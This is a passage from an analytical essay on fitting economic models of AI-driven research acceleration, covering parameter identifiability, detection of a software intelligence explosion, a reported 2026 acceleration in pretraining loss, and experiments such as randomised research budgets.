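By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If the rest is compute, γ is about two-thirds and the returns fall to a third of their previous value. The ratio of 1.2 in the central example becomes 0.4, and the 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63. Progress would then slow after full automation unless compute kept growing.

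### Parameters from a regime that has not occurred

If a company increases labour and compute by the same factor every year, its research input grows by that factor whatever σ is. Better accounts of its past spending would therefore not help estimate σ, and the posterior would be the same as the prior. But σ matters if AI then multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed. With a compute share of two-thirds at the start, research input would rise by a factor of 1.5 if σ = 0.5, 10 if σ = 1 and 126 if σ = 2.

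Deployment delays are even harder to estimate, because the time it takes to put a new AI model to work as a researcher has no effect on progress while humans do the research. That time could be decisive after full automation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that any fixed delay prevents software quality from becoming infinite in its version of the Jones law. Growth would still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the exponents that Chan and colleagues used, the logarithm of software quality would eventually double about every 6.4 months.

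Estimating automation also requires extrapolation. Tadepalli fits a distribution to the lengths of 96 tasks and infers that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This rate has to hold far beyond the sampled tasks, and in this model AI never automates all of the work. Data from 2025 and 2026 can test the early part of such a curve, but the later part still depends on the assumed shape.

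### How soon an observer could detect acceleration

Li and colleagues also calculate how much evidence an ideal observer would need to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times and each multiplies software quality by the same factor. Under steady growth they arrive at a constant average rate, while under acceleration each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The observer knows the exact date of every improvement, the initial rate and the size of the possible speed-up, and decides once. The table shows how much evidence the observer needs to keep the chance of either error at 5% or less, using the exponents of 1.40 and 1.01 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months.

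| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decision | Average time left before explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Acceleration can be detected earlier when improvements are small, because there are many more waiting times to compare. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, the evidence after n improvements grows roughly as ℓ²n³, so the number of improvements needed to detect acceleration is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). Acceleration would be harder to detect if the true exponents are small, since halving both would halve ℓ and require about 59% more improvements.

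A real observer has a harder task because companies keep many improvements secret, nobody can date them exactly, and the acceleration may begin partway through the record. If the observer knows only that the speed-up is greater than zero, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because the speed-up could be arbitrarily small. But a real observer may have evidence that the model omits, such as a company's own records of how much research AI does.

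Uncertainty about the exponents also gives the forecast a very long tail. The wait after full automation exceeds t years only if λ − β is below 1/(g × t), where g is the initial growth rate. If values of λ − β just above zero are plausible, the probability of a wait longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t. The average wait is then infinite, even if an explosion is certain eventually.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a prior that matches one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals for λ/β, from 0.73 to 2.09. Given a ratio above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. A simulated average would be meaningless because it would keep jumping as more draws were added. Forecasters should report the median and the probabilities of particular dates instead.

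### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Only departures from steady growth can separate the exponents, so the recent acceleration may be the most valuable part of the record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would instead suggest a slowdown.

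As a rough calculation, suppose OpenAI's effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, with training compute rising fourfold and efficiency threefold. If the old relationship between effective compute and loss still held, effective compute would have to grow at least 12⁷-fold a year, or about 36 million-fold, for loss to fall seven times as fast. Extra chips could explain only a small part of that growth, so something else must have changed.

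AI may have sped up the research. Human researchers may also have found an unusually good method, or the company may have greatly increased its compute for experiments. The training data may also have come to include more code like the test code, which would lower this loss without an equal gain elsewhere. Stockfish had a comparable jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, so a sudden improvement in software need not be the start of a feedback loop.

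To use the loss data in a fit, a modeller would need monthly figures for staff, experiment compute and AI use over the same period. Without them, automation, λ or chance could each explain the change, and the weight given to each will depend largely on the priors. Further data could narrow the possibilities, because a single new method would probably produce a burst of progress followed by slower growth, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep raising the growth rate. A similar acceleration on unrelated text would also make a change in the training data a less likely explanation.

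### Experiments that would separate the parameters

Comparing companies or research fields adds useful variation only if they share the same exponents. Research fields seem to have different exponents, since their ratios range from 0.83 for chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Companies are more alike, but they learn from one another and tend to expand at the same time. A hierarchical model, which lets exponents differ while assuming they come from a common distribution, would be safer than pooling all the data.

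Randomising budgets would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, though they note that this would be expensive. Doubling all of a team's inputs should multiply its rate of progress by 2^λ, which is 1.5, 2.3 or 5.3 for the three pairs in the central example. These differences are large enough to detect even with noisy measurements. However, λ may be higher for one team than for the whole field, where more teams are likely to duplicate one another's work.

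Estimating σ would take a more extreme experiment. With a compute share of two-thirds, doubling labour alone raises research input by 20% if σ = 0.5, 26% if σ = 1 and 30% if σ = 2. A tenfold increase multiplies it by 1.4, 2.2 and 3.0 respectively, which are much easier to tell apart. Few companies could hire ten times as many people for a trial, but companies could vary the number of AI agents instead, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. They also suggest a cheaper survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

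Measuring research speed-ups would help show how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, and it seems to be rising. But the 15% threshold assumes that λ/β is 1. With a ratio of 2.1, from the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself.

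The 9% also relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which vary widely. A METR survey of technical workers found speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff survey. A randomised trial that gave some researchers a more capable AI model than others would measure the relevant effect more directly, provided it tracked finished research and not just lines of code.

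### Is a fit still worth doing?

A fit can rule out many combinations of parameter values that each look reasonable alone. Suppose a modeller gives λ and β independent uniform priors from 0.5 to 2.5, and the record limits their ratio λ/β to between 1.0 and 1.4. This excludes 79% of the combinations the priors allow. A forecaster who chose the two exponents separately could easily pick an excluded combination. For example, λ = 2 and β = 0.5 would imply software growth of 2.0 a year instead of 0.6.

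A fit can also show which priors strongly affect the forecast. In the same example, the time to explosion after full automation still ranges from 2.3 years to arbitrarily long, so anyone who quotes a narrower range must have another source for it. Companies and governments can likewise use Tadepalli's finding about efficiency growth to decide which measurement to improve first.

The case against fitting is that people may trust a posterior more than an openly stated guess, even when the two are nearly the same. Published estimates can also look more independent than they are. Chan and colleagues based their 17-month calculation on Ho and Whitfill's exponents, and Li and colleagues then used the same exponents for their detection times, which they clearly label as illustrations. A reader of both papers might think two studies supported λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, when both relied on the same estimates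 from a few average growth rates.

On balance, the fit is worth doing, since it takes little computing time and can show that a forecast is inconsistent with history. But forecasters should publish the forecast from the prior next to the one from the posterior, and repeat the fit with at least two other priors along the ridge, such as priors centred on exponents half as large and twice as large. If the forecast date moves by years while the fit to history stays the same, the date comes from the prior.
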